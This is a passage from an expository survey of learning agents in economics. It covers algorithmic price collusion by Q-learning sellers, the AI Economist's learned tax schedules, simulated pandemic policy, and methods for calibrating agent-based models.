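The profit gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. The experiments covered 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average gain lay between 0.70 and 0.90. It was 0.85 in the settings studied most closely, or a profit of about 0.32 per firm. The gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. In another variant, it dropped below 0.60 when a rival entered and left the market at random.

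To test whether the algorithms punished price cuts, the researchers waited until both had settled and then forced one to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm responded by charging about 1.54, regardless of the size of the cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The firm that cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted profits, and more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable. After a small cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would not be expected if prices were simply drifting back to their resting point.

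Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment worthwhile. When they reduced the discount factor *δ* to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, of which up to 0.12 could be due to the limited choice of prices. Algorithms without memory, which cannot react to a past price cut, also priced almost competitively.

With learning and exploration rates in the middle of the tested range, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Simulated training would therefore save time, but the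 algorithm would still have to learn to coordinate with its actual competitor.

### Prices the algorithm did not charge

The update formula changes only the estimate for the price the firm charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, doubt that a firm would throw away so much information. Even a simple shopkeeper can infer from today's sales how many customers would have bought at other prices.

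In one simulation, two firms sell identical products that cost 2 each. Buyers want one unit in total at any price up to 10 and buy it from the cheaper firm. If the prices are equal, the firms share the sale. The pricing algorithms ignore future profits and have no memory, so they cannot learn to punish a rival's price cuts. Competitive prices are 2.03 or 2.13. Algorithms that updated their profit estimate only for the price they had charged still settled at high prices, with a median of 8.34 over 100 runs and a minimum of 5.06.

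Outdated estimates can cause this. If both firms charge 8.34, each earns half of 6.34, or 3.17. A firm that cut its price to 8.24 would win the whole market and earn 6.24, but it may have tried 8.24 earlier, when its rival was cheaper, and sold nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, each failure lowers the firm's estimate of what 8.24 earns by 10%. After 13 failures, an estimate that starts at 12 falls to 3.05, which is below 3.17, so the algorithm stops trying 8.24 even though it would now be the better price.

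Asker and colleagues then let each algorithm calculate what every possible price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and update all its estimates together. They call this synchronous learning, and they call updating only the estimate for the price charged asynchronous learning. The terms describe how one algorithm updates its table, not the order in which agents act. With synchronous learning, all 100 runs settled at a price of 2.13 after about 105 periods.

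To calculate the profit it would have earned at every other price, a firm needs to know its competitor's price and how customers would respond. But even algorithms programmed only with the rule that higher prices never increase sales could rule out some of their mistaken estimates, which lowered prices far more than random experiments did. More competition also lowered prices. With five firms that ignored future profits, even the algorithms that updated only their estimate for the price they charged showed little tendency to settle above competitive levels.

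When the algorithms valued future profits and remembered past prices, full information lowered prices significantly, but not to the competitive level. Punishment can explain part of the remaining gap, but Asker and colleagues compared these runs with others in which the algorithms could not react to past prices, and concluded that a significant part of the gap had nothing to do with punishment.

### Collusion or failed learning

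The dispute over whether the algorithms collude or merely learn badly is partly about artefacts, which are results caused by an assumption that the modeller thought was incidental. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the workings of the algorithm that Calvano and colleagues used and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains mathematically how high prices can arise without punishment. For example, two algorithms might each choose between a high and a low price. The low price always earns more in the current period, but both algorithms earn more when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one. If both are charging the high price, one eventually tries the low price as an experiment, finds it profitable, and switches. The other soon follows. Both then earn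 little, so their estimates of what the low price earns fall. Neither has tried the high price recently, so their estimates for it still reflect the time when both charged it. The high price soon looks better again, and both return to it.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". The algorithms experiment independently, but their errors become linked because each algorithm's profit depends on what the other does. This happens only if the algorithms update their estimates for rarely used prices more slowly than those for common ones. If an algorithm updates all its estimates at the same speed, the coupling disappears, and it learns to avoid any price that is always worse than another. They prove that coupling can sustain the high prices in the market studied by Asker and colleagues.

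Exploration can link algorithms in other ways. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2020) reviews a simulation by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which firms try the prices that could plausibly be the most profitable. If demand is not too noisy, competing firms find the same prices promising and test them together, so they never learn that undercutting is profitable. Klein also discusses a rule much like the one used by IBM's trial-and-error sellers, in which firms continue in the same direction after a success and reverse after a failure. Huck, Normann and Oechssler found that firms using this rule to set quantities reached the cartel outcome, but Izquierdo and Izquierdo later showed that small changes to the profits were enough to prevent it.

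Calvano and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the objection that their algorithms failed to learn. In about half of the sessions with the settings they studied most closely, each algorithm's final rule was the best possible response to the other's along the path of prices the two actually charged, and in the rest it came close. When exploration was brief, best responses were much less common, although profits stayed high. So the evidence for punishment that looks deliberate is strongest where the algorithms had plenty of time to experiment, which is also where learning takes longest.

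For algorithms without memory, Calvano and colleagues found nearly competitive prices, while Asker and colleagues found prices close to monopoly. The studies differ in how similar the products are, in the initial estimates, and in how the algorithms explore, but no single difference obviously explains the gap. When Asker and colleagues added random experiments in a further test, prices fell only slightly.

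Firms would also choose the learning and exploration rates themselves. A firm that experiments more makes it harder for its competitor to learn. Calvano and colleagues treat the rates as fixed and suggest a model in which firms choose them strategically as a possible next step. The range of 0.70 to 0.90 therefore applies to settings that researchers chose, and a firm interested in its own profit might choose others.

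Q-learning algorithms can also produce price wars. Klein simulated two Q-learning firms that took turns setting prices. With only a few possible prices, the firms often settled on high prices and punished price cuts. With more possible prices, they increasingly moved in cycles, in which prices fell gradually and then jumped. The IBM simulations showed the same pattern, although average prices in Klein's simulations stayed above the competitive level.

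### Petrol stations and pricing dashboards

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms rarely reveal what software they use. The best-known study, by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020), covers German petrol stations. According to Asker and colleagues, it found that margins rose by up to 38% at about the time stations appeared to adopt pricing algorithms. The researchers inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour. The result supports the concern that pricing software can raise prices, but it does not show how. Punishment, mistaken estimates and coupling could all raise margins, and so could a supplier that designed its software to avoid competition between its own customers.

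Simple pricing rules can also fail without causing a price war or collusion. Klein recounts a 2011 case in which one Amazon seller's program priced a biology textbook 25% above a competitor's copy every day, while the competitor's program matched the new price. The price reached $23 million. At that growth rate, a $100 book would pass $20 million after 55 days.

Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) report in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* that fixed pricing rules are far more common in online retail than reinforcement learning. In their experiment, 966 people designed rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial software. Each rule set a starting price and how to respond after having the lower price or being undercut. In each game, two rules competed for 50 periods, at prices from 2 to 10 and with no production costs. The cheaper seller made the only sale in each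 period. Each pair of participants played five games and could revise their rules between games.

Without advice, the average market price was 3.43, above the competitive price of 2 but far below the cartel price of 10. About 35% of the rules were undercutting rules, but few participants built one that undercut to the bottom and then returned to the maximum, as in IBM's price cycle. When the dashboard offered such a rule in a menu, about 30% of choices were of this type. People will therefore readily adopt this cycle from a software provider, even though they rarely design it themselves.

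The dashboard's advice affected prices as well. A warning about price wars raised the average to 4.13. Another version recommended starting at 10 and copying the competitor's price, explained that both sellers would profit if both did this, and provided a button to set it up. This version raised the average to 5.28, and 40% of the rules were of this copying type, compared with 8% without advice. Access to a chatbot that gave neutral advice had no significant effect.

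Hillenbrand and colleagues also tested whether higher prices required both sellers to get the same advice. They matched first-game rules from each version against rules designed without advice. Rules from the version with the button still raised the price, but by only 0.63, compared with 1.85 in the original pairs. Much of the increase therefore came from pairing sellers who had seen the same recommendation.

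Language models given the same task produced a wide range of prices. Llama 3.3 produced lower prices than people who had no advice, while models that reasoned at length before answering mostly chose high starting prices and copying rules. When the pairings included different reasoning models, the average was 5.20, but this figure comes from only 15 pairs. The participants were also not professional sellers, so the experiment is better evidence of how advice can influence the choice of rules than of what real sellers will charge.

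### From one rule to another

The table puts most of these results on the profit gain scale used by Calvano and colleagues, where 0 is the profit from the competitive equilibrium and 1 is the cartel profit. The markets differ, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Rule | What prices do | Profit gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted undercutting, two sellers (Kephart and colleagues) | Fall slowly, then jump | 0.62 |
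| Q-learning with foresight, two sellers (Kephart and colleagues) | Short cycles near the monopoly price | 0.96 |
| Q-learning with foresight and memory (Calvano and colleagues) | Stay high or cycle; cuts bring punishment | 0.85 |
| No foresight, updates only the charged price (Asker and colleagues) | Settle at a high level | 0.79 at the median price |
| No foresight, updates every price (Asker and colleagues) | Fall to the competitive level | 0 |
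| Rules designed by people without advice (Hillenbrand and colleagues) | Fairly steady | 0.18 |
| Rules designed by people offered a copying rule (Hillenbrand and colleagues) | Fairly steady | 0.41 |

Prices stay above the competitive level under most changes to the rules. Even in the IBM price wars, sellers kept more than half of the possible gain, so the original description of the wars as a failure for sellers was only partly right. The exception in the table is the case where algorithms have full information about alternative prices and ignore the future. Asker and colleagues found that prices rose again once their fully informed algorithms valued future profits.

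How much prices rise, the pattern they follow, the reason for both and the remedy all depend on the rule. Preventing algorithms from reacting to a competitor's past prices would remove the punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed, but the algorithms in the main experiment by Asker and colleagues charged too much even without any memory of past prices. Those algorithms lowered their prices when given more information about demand and competitors' prices. In a market where sellers punish price cuts, however, the information about competitors would make cuts easier to detect and respond to.

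## Can economies of learning agents be used to design taxes and other policies?

In the pricing simulations, only the sellers learned. Modellers can also make the government learn by adding a social planner, an agent that sets tax rates or other policies to raise a measure of social welfare. Workers then adapt to the taxes, and the planner adjusts the taxes as their work changes. The best-known example is the AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce. Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced it in *The AI Economist* (2020) and tried one of its tax schedules on people. In a 2021 paper, also titled *The AI Economist*, they reworked the experiments and added a test on a problem that economists had already solved.

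### Wood, stone and houses

In the 2021 version, four agents share a 25-by-25 grid, or ten agents share a 40-by-40 grid. They move around, gather wood and stone, and trade these materials for up to 10 coins a unit. An agent can also use one unit of wood and one of stone to build a house, which earns the agent 10 to 30 coins depending on its skill. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

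Each worker learns to raise its utility, which depends on income and labour:

*u* = (*C*<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1)/(1 − *η*) − *L*.

Here *C* is the agent's coins after tax and *L* is all the labour it has done so far. The constant *η*, set at 0.23, makes each extra coin worth less than the one before. Building a house takes 2.1 units of labour, moving or gathering takes 0.21, and trading takes 0.05. The reward at each step is the change in *u*.

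At the start of each tax year, the planner chooses a rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in steps of 5%, so there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules. As in most real income taxes, each rate applies only to the part of an agent's income that falls inside the bracket. All agents share the revenue equally. The planner sees agents' incomes and market prices but not their skills.

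For example, an agent might have 500 coins and the materials for a house worth 10 coins. Without tax, building the house adds about 2.4 to the first part of the agent's utility, so it is worth the 2.1 units of labour it takes. If the planner taxes those 10 coins at 20% in a four-agent economy, the agent gets a quarter of the tax back and is left with 8.5 coins. These add only about 2.0, so the agent does better by resting.

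After training, the less skilled agents gathered and sold materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built houses, although nobody had assigned them these jobs.

### What the planner tries to raise

Both versions use a welfare measure that multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, which adds up the differences between all pairs of agents (counting each pair twice) and divides the sum by 2*N* times the total for *N* agents. Because the index can reach only (*N* − 1)/*N*, the formula rescales it:

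equality = 1 − Gini × *N*/(*N* − 1).

Equality is then 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything.

| Coins of the four agents | Total | Gini | Equality | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 10, 10, 70 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 15, 15, 15, 45 | 90 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 60 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 40 |

The second economy scores higher than the first although its output is 10% lower. The third scores the same as the first, although three agents have what they had before and the fourth has lost 60 coins.

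This is a general property of the measure. If *x<sub>k</sub>* is the number of coins of the *k*-th poorest agent, the score equals

the sum over all agents of *x<sub>k</sub>* × 2(*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1).

With four agents, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. The coins the richest agent keeps add nothing to the score, so that agent's work raises it only through the tax and trade it brings to the others. The score also leaves out labour, so a planner could raise it by making everyone work harder, even if they all ended up less happy.

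Zheng and colleagues also trained planners on a second measure, which they call utilitarian. It does take labour into account, because it averages the agents' utilities, with more weight on agents who have fewer coins.

### Training both sides at once

Reinforcement learning is easiest when the same action keeps earning the same reward. Here, changing the tax rates changes what workers earn from the same work, and when workers respond by working differently, the planner gains a different amount from the same rates. Each side is therefore learning from experience of behavior that the other has since changed.

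Training is most likely to fail at the start. An untrained planner sets random tax rates, many of them very high, while untrained workers waste labour on actions that earn nothing. The workers may learn that doing nothing is best, which leaves the planner with no income to tax and nothing to learn from.

Zheng and colleagues therefore train in stages. In the first phase there are no taxes, and the penalty for working rises gradually so that workers can learn to earn a living before it becomes large. The second phase introduces taxes and lasts a billion steps. At first the planner can set a tax rate of at most 10% in any bracket, and this limit rises to 100% over the first 27 million steps.

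The planner also receives an entropy bonus, an extra reward for being unpredictable. Entropy is the average of −log *π*, where *π* is the probability of the action the planner takes. For one bracket with 21 possible rates, entropy is 0 if the planner always picks the same rate and about 3.04 (log 21) if it picks all rates equally often. A large bonus early in the second phase keeps the tax rates varied, so workers learn to respond to many schedules. The bonus then shrinks over 50 million steps so that the planner can settle on schedules that raise welfare.

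All workers share a single neural network. They behave differently because the network receives each worker's skill, location and possessions as inputs. Sharing the network speeds up training, since a strategy that one worker discovers becomes available to all of them.

### Comparison with the Saez formula

The main rival to the learned taxes is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra coin of income at income level *z*:

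*τ*(*z*) = [1 − *G*(*z*)] / [1 − *G*(*z*) + *a*(*z*) *e*].

*G*(*z*) is how much society values an extra coin for people who earn more than *z*, compared with an extra coin for the average person. *a*(*z*) is the number of people who earn about *z* relative to the number who earn more. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which income rises when the share that people keep after tax rises by 1%. If *G* = 0.4, *a* = 1.5 and *e* = 0.4, the best rate is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.6) = 50%. If people respond more strongly, with *e* = 3, the best rate falls to 12%.

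The formula applies to an economy in which everyone decides once how much to work and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. Zheng and colleagues simulated such an economy with 100 workers. The learned tax schedule closely matched the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the training method can find the best taxes in a simple case, but it can't confirm the result in the world of wood and stone, where nobody knows the best taxes.

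In that world, the learned taxes raised utilitarian welfare by 8% and the equality-productivity score by 12% over the formula with four agents. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The comparison also included an economy without taxes and one with rates adapted from the US federal income tax. Across six maps and both welfare measures, the learned taxes did better in every comparison except one, in which their lead over the US schedule was not statistically significant.

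The size of the gain depends partly on how well the researchers apply the formula. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported a larger gain of 16% on the equality-productivity score. They had estimated the formula's elasticity by regression from the incomes agents earned at different tax rates. For the 2021 version, they tried many values and kept the one that gave the formula its best result. In the four-agent economy, this was about 3, whereas a regression gave 0.87. The 2020 comparison may therefore have used a poorly chosen elasticity, although other changes between the versions could also explain the smaller gain in 2021.

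Trade helps explain why the two elasticities differ so much. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder buys fewer materials. The price of materials falls, and the two least skilled agents earn less, although their incomes never reach that bracket. The Saez formula does not include such effects.

The learned schedule is odd. With four agents, it taxes income between 39 and 160 coins most heavily and has low rates just below and just above that range. Zheng and colleagues say they cannot explain such schedules intuitively. One possible reason is that a bracket in a tiny economy may contain only one taxpayer. Only the most skilled agent reaches the 204–510 bracket, so the rate there is in effect a personal tax, even though the rules forbid the planner to treat agents differently. The smaller gains with ten agents fit this explanation but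 don't prove it. On maps divided by water, the schedule also depended on which agents started on the side with more resources. The researchers see this as a sign of adaptability, but it also means a schedule learned on one map may be wrong for another.

### How the workers learned to avoid tax

Some agents learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. Zheng and colleagues observed this under both the learned taxes and the Saez formula, which charged lower rates on some high incomes than on middle ones.

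Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 160 coins and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins a year, or 160 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 320 coins in the second, it pays 80 + 16 = 96 coins. Moving income like this saves nothing under a schedule whose rates only rise with income, and Zheng and colleagues did not see agents do it under the US schedule.

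This result shows an advantage of learned behaviour, because a modeller who wrote the workers' rules by hand might never have thought of the trick. The learned taxes still outperformed the alternatives, since the planner had trained against workers who were using it. But the agents could only time their income and had no way to hide it, so the planner never faced tax evasion.

### A test with people

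In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax schedule on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute versions of the game under different tax systems, in random order, and received a bonus proportional to their utility. The researchers removed trading because they could not design a usable interface for it. They also made building the only action that required labour, and divided the tax bracket limits by three because people produced less than the AI agents.

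The outcome depended on the welfare measure. In 51 games with 58 participants, the learned schedule had a significantly better equality-productivity score than no taxes, but was only comparable to the Saez and US schedules. In a second batch of 60 games, it beat all three alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to the utility of poorer players.

The experiment used one fixed tax schedule, which the researchers had picked because it performed well among AI agents. The 16% gain came from a planner that could change its rates every tax year, and the researchers never tested that planner with people.

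The researchers left out 14 of 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of lost connections or idle players. This filter is risky because output is one of the two factors in the equality-productivity score, and a tax that discouraged people from working would also produce games with low output.

Some people also used houses to block others from wood and stone or to trap them in corners. The AI agents could have done the same, but they had learned to trade instead.

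### From houses to a pandemic

Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, applied the same method to the United States during COVID-19. Their agents are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each of which chooses how strict its restrictions should be. The planner is the federal government, which can pay people up to $55 a day. Every government tries to maximise

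*F* = *αH* + (1 − *α*)*E*,

where *H* is a health index based on deaths, *E* is an index of economic output, and *α* is the weight on health.

The simulation uses a standard epidemic model for each state and predicts unemployment from past changes in restrictions. Trott and colleagues fitted both parts to data from 2020, then entered the policies that governments actually followed up to April 2021 and compared the results with what happened. For 2021, the simulation accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. This forecast was out-of-sample except that simulated vaccination, which started in January 2021, proceeded at a pace chosen to match the actual trend.

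Compared with the actual policies, the learned ones were stricter at the start and relaxed sooner. They led to fewer deaths and higher average unemployment. Welfare rose 4.7% for the federal government and also improved for 33 of the 51 state-level governments. These gains are simulated, and no data can show what would have happened under the learned policies in reality. The comparison with 2021 data only tested predictions under the policies that governments had chosen.

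The learned federal policy paid out only $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in actual payments. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the weight on health relative to the economy in the federal government's welfare measure, the learned payments rose more than a hundredfold, to $4.4 trillion. The simulation also treats everyone in a state alike, so it cannot represent the case for helping people who have lost their jobs.

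Trott and colleagues list other limits. In their model, infections never cross state lines and people never tire of restrictions, and the training used data that nobody had in March 2020. When they tested the effect of errors in the fitted responses, the gain held up under most of them but not under the most extreme combinations. They also kept the learned policies simple enough to inspect and found, for example, that states tended to relax restrictions merely because time had passed, which a policymaker might want to rule out. They call the work a proof of concept and do not endorse its policies for actual use.

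### Larger economies

Later work has made the simulated economies larger and more conventional. *TaxAI* (2023) uses the Bewley-Aiyagari model, in which households with uncertain incomes save for bad years. The simulator is calibrated to real data and designed for up to 10,000 agents. The paper compares seven learning algorithms with two established economic methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that the learning algorithms achieved higher welfare than the established methods and that the households learned to avoid tax. Rawat suggests that the AI Economist's smaller world could not have revealed such behaviour, but its agents had already learned to shift income between years.

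A 2025 successor by Mi and colleagues replaces the individual households in the planner's calculations with a summary of the whole population. According to Rawat, the taxes it learned produced four times as much output per person as the Saez formula and nineteen times as much as the US tax schedule. Any tax reform is unlikely to multiply a real country's output by nineteen, so the figure more likely reflects a peculiarity of the simulated economy or a poor implementation of the US schedule.

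ABIDES-Economist, a simulator published in 2024, includes households, firms, a central bank and a government. Users can choose which of them learn and which follow fixed rules, so they can see what changes when learning replaces a hand-written rule. Rawat describes a 2024 experiment of this kind by Brusatin and colleagues. Their economy had 1,000 households and 120 firms, 100 of which sold consumer goods and initially set prices by following trends. Total output rose each time the researchers replaced more of these sellers with Q-learners, though in some cases it also became more volatile.

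Other studies in Rawat's survey deal with climate and monetary policy. In RICE-N, a simulation of climate negotiations, regions of the world learn how much to cut emissions and what tariffs to charge. Changing the negotiation rules materially changed climate and economic outcomes in the same underlying economy.

Hinterlang and Taenzer trained a simulated central bank in a model fitted to US data, in which the rest of the economy did not learn. They then tested the bank's interest-rate rules in eleven other economic models and found that inflation and output varied less than under standard rules. Tax studies would benefit from the same kind of test, because a planner may learn to exploit quirks of the one economy it trained in.

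### What learning removes and what it brings in

When agents learn, researchers don't have to write each one's behaviour by hand. Learning also partly answers the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that behaviour observed under an old policy may change under a new one. Learning agents can adjust to new taxes, but how they adjust depends on a utility function that the researchers chose. Zheng and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that this adjustment lets their method avoid the critique altogether.

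Zheng and colleagues set skills and labour costs so that agents had to plan how to earn money and so that incomes roughly resembled the US distribution in 2018. Many other combinations of labour costs and utility functions might meet both conditions equally well while making workers respond differently to taxes. In the earlier example, a 20% tax stopped the agent from building a house with a labour cost of 2.1 units. If the labour cost were 1.9 units, the agent would build the house despite the tax.

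The modeller also decides which actions agents can take. Workers in the AI Economist cannot move abroad, retrain or hide income, so the planner can tax them without causing any of these responses. But they can shift income from one year to the next far more easily than a salaried employee can. Rawat calls the AI Economist's results "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because the ranking of tax systems could change if agents had other ways to respond.

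How agents explore can also affect the result, as it did for the pricing algorithms. Rawat compared learning methods on a textbook economy with a single household, for which economists can calculate the best behaviour. That behaviour scored 45.86, compared with 45.82 for the type of algorithm used in the AI Economist and 45.17 for another common algorithm. Learning therefore worked well with one agent and a known answer, though the choice of algorithm made some difference.

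With many learners there may be several equilibria, and training might end in any of them, or in none. Rawat points out that in most such research, "convergence" only means that further training stopped changing the agents' behaviour. The AI Economist does not specify which equilibrium its method should reach. It repeats its main experiments with ten random seeds, but every run follows the same sequence of no taxes, then low taxes, then any taxes. Starting from high taxes might lead workers to different habits and the planner to a different schedule, but Rawat notes that the study never tested this.

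Curry and colleagues found several distinct outcomes in a simulated economy with 100 workers, ten firms and a government. They checked each outcome by retraining one agent, with all other agents' behaviour held fixed, to see whether it could do better. A large improvement shows that the outcome is not an equilibrium, but a small one is weaker evidence that it is, because the retrained agent may have missed a better strategy.

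In most of these studies, the learning agents represent people, firms or governments. If they represented AI workers, training might be a more realistic way to produce their behaviour, but the modeller would still have to guess their goals.

### Replication and use by governments

The 2021 version of the AI Economist confirmed that learned taxes could outperform the Saez formula in the simulated world, but the same team carried out both studies. Salesforce published the simulation's code, so an independent replication is possible, but Rawat doesn't mention one in his discussion of the system. Later researchers have mostly adapted the approach to new economies, which tests whether the training method works elsewhere but doesn't check the original results.

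None of the three Salesforce studies reports that a government used its policies. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues declined to endorse their tax schedule for the real economy, and the 2021 version describes the results as not ready for use. Trott and colleagues wrote in 2021 that policymakers had not widely adopted machine learning of any kind. Rawat's 2026 survey covers practical uses of reinforcement learning in areas such as online recommendations, advertising auctions and inventory management, but all the tax, climate and monetary policies it describes come from simulations.

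## How are the model's parameters set?

Zheng and colleagues had no measurement of how much labour it takes to build a house in the AI Economist, so they chose a value. Most agent-based models contain values like this, and modellers calibrate them by methods ranging from looking them up to searching through thousands of runs of the model.

### Reading values from records

Some parameters correspond to things people already record, such as the age distribution of a country's homeowners (Platt, 2019, *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*). In some simple models of firms, nearly every parameter is like this. Where no record exists, modellers may ask an expert or use a figure from a similar place. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) mentions a model of the UK economy during COVID-19 whose builders took changes in consumer spending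 from an economist's educated guesses.

The two servers from the first section show how direct measurement works. The unknown parameter is *p*, the share of the hundred agents that reconsider at each step. Nobody joins the busier server, so its load falls by the number of agents that leave. If server A goes from 60 jobs to 54, six agents reconsidered, which suggests that *p* is 0.1. But one step is a small sample. If the true value of *p* is 0.18, an estimate from one step has a standard error of about 0.05, and ten steps reduce this to about 0.016.

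### Matching stylised facts

Many parameters, such as how strongly a trader reacts to a trend, are not recorded anywhere, so economists usually work backwards from the model's output. Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, call the most common procedure indirect calibration. The modeller lists the stylised facts to explain, writes the model, runs it many times, and keeps the parameter values that reproduce those facts. The modeller then uses the model with those values for policy experiments.

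Matching stylised facts may rule out very few parameter values. Suppose the stylised facts about the servers are that they take turns being busier and that the peak settles at no more than 60 jobs. By the formula for the settled load, every *p* above 0 and up to one third reproduces both. The method can also lead to circular reasoning. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, criticise modellers who tune a model to a set of facts and then present its match with those facts as validation.

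### Recovering *p* from a peak load

A number narrows the choice more than a general pattern does. Suppose the operator kept only the average load on the busier server, which was 55 jobs. The formula gives

55 = 100/(2 − *p*), so 2 − *p* = 100/55 = 1.818 and *p* ≈ 0.18.

Any error in the 55 carries over to *p*. Near this value, each extra job on the busier server raises the estimate by about 0.033.

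| Possible error in the average load | Range of loads | Range of *p* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 jobs | 54.5 to 55.5 | 0.17 to 0.20 |
| 1 job | 54 to 56 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| 2 jobs | 53 to 57 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| 5 jobs | 50 to 60 | 0 to 0.33 |

The last row is roughly what the operator would face with a reading from a single step. Because chance decides which agents reconsider, the load on the busier server usually lies anywhere between 50 and 60 when *p* is 0.18. Such a reading could not tell the operator whether *p* is close to zero or close to one third, where the busier server reaches its capacity. Averaging over many steps narrows the range. (Chance also lifts the long-run average slightly above the formula's value, but correcting for this changes *p* by only about 0.01.)

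Two consecutive readings are much better than one, because the difference between them usually shows how many agents left. So the choice of summary statistics often determines which parameters modellers can estimate from the data at all. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona consider this choice crucial and think modellers overlook it.

### Simulated moments

Few models have a formula that a modeller can solve for the unknown parameter. The method of simulated moments runs the model at many candidate values instead. A moment is a summary number, such as an average, a variance or the correlation between one period and the next. The method looks for the parameters *θ* that minimise

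*J*(*θ*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>* [*m<sub>k</sub>*(data) − *m<sub>k</sub>*(*θ*)]².

Here *m<sub>k</sub>*(data) is the *k*-th moment in the real data, *m<sub>k</sub>*(*θ*) is its average over many simulated runs, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight on that moment. Modelers often give more weight to moments that can be estimated precisely from the data. The full version of this method uses the inverse of the moments' covariance matrix, which also accounts for correlations between moments.

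For example, the server operator might have records from two weeks. In one, the busier server had 55 jobs on average, with a standard error of 1. In the other, an average of 11 agents left the busier server at each step, with a standard error of 0.5. Dividing 1 by each squared standard error gives weights of 1 and 4. The operator can use the formula here instead of the simulation.

| *p* | Load on the busier server | Agents leaving it | *J* |
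| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 | 54.9 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.20 | 55.6 | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.22 | 56.2 | 12.4 | 8.8 |

The best value is just under 0.20. The load alone gave an estimate of 0.18, but the count of departures is more precise and raises it.

Fagiolo and colleagues object that the choice of moments is arbitrary and that different choices can give different estimates. Moments can also miss important features of the data. Platt generated a series in which the typical size of random shocks doubled partway through, from 0.1 to 0.2. The method of simulated moments estimated both values at 1, the top of the allowed range, because its moments summarised the whole series instead of each period separately. The same problem could arise with records of AI agents if a developer updated the underlying model halfway through.

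### Bayesian estimation without a likelihood

The method of simulated moments returns one best value. Bayesian estimation gives a probability to every possible value, so it also shows how uncertain the answer is. It uses Bayes' rule:

*P*(*θ* | data) ∝ *P*(data | *θ*) × *P*(*θ*).

The prior, *P*(*θ*), describes what the modeller believed about *θ*, the model's parameters, before seeing the data. The likelihood, *P*(data | *θ*), is the probability that the model would produce exactly these data if its parameters were *θ*. Almost nobody can write down the likelihood for an agent-based model, because each run combines a huge number of interacting random choices.

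Approximate Bayesian computation replaces the likelihood with simulation. Its simplest version would estimate *p* for the servers as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 values of *p* at random between 0 and 1.
2. Run the model for each value and record the average load on the busier server.
3. Rank the runs by how close this load is to 55.
4. Keep the closest 100 runs and discard the rest.
5. Use the distribution of *p* among the kept runs as the estimate.

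If every run followed the formula exactly, the 100 kept values would lie between about 0.13 and 0.23. Much of this width comes from keeping 10% of the runs. Keeping only the closest ten would narrow the range to between 0.177 and 0.187, which would be misleadingly precise if the measured load could be wrong by a whole job.

Grazzini and colleagues introduced another approach in 2017, which estimates the likelihood itself from simulated output. For each candidate value, the program runs the model, smooths a histogram of the output into a curve, and multiplies the heights of the curve at the real observations. A search algorithm moves through the possible values in random steps, spending more time where the resulting probability is high. The method treats observations as independent, so it ignores their order. It would give the same score to a server whose load alternated between 55 and 45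 as to one whose load stayed at 55 for a month and then at 45 for the next.

*Calibrating Agent-Based Models with Linear Regressions* (Carrella, Bailey and Madsen, 2020) proposes estimating the parameters with a regression. The modeller runs the model at many random parameter values, fits a regression that predicts those values from the output, and then applies it to the real data to estimate the parameters. In the server example, a sufficiently flexible regression would give approximately *p* = 2 − 100/*h*, where *h* is the load on the busier server. With this method, the modeller no longer has to define a distance between simulated and real data.

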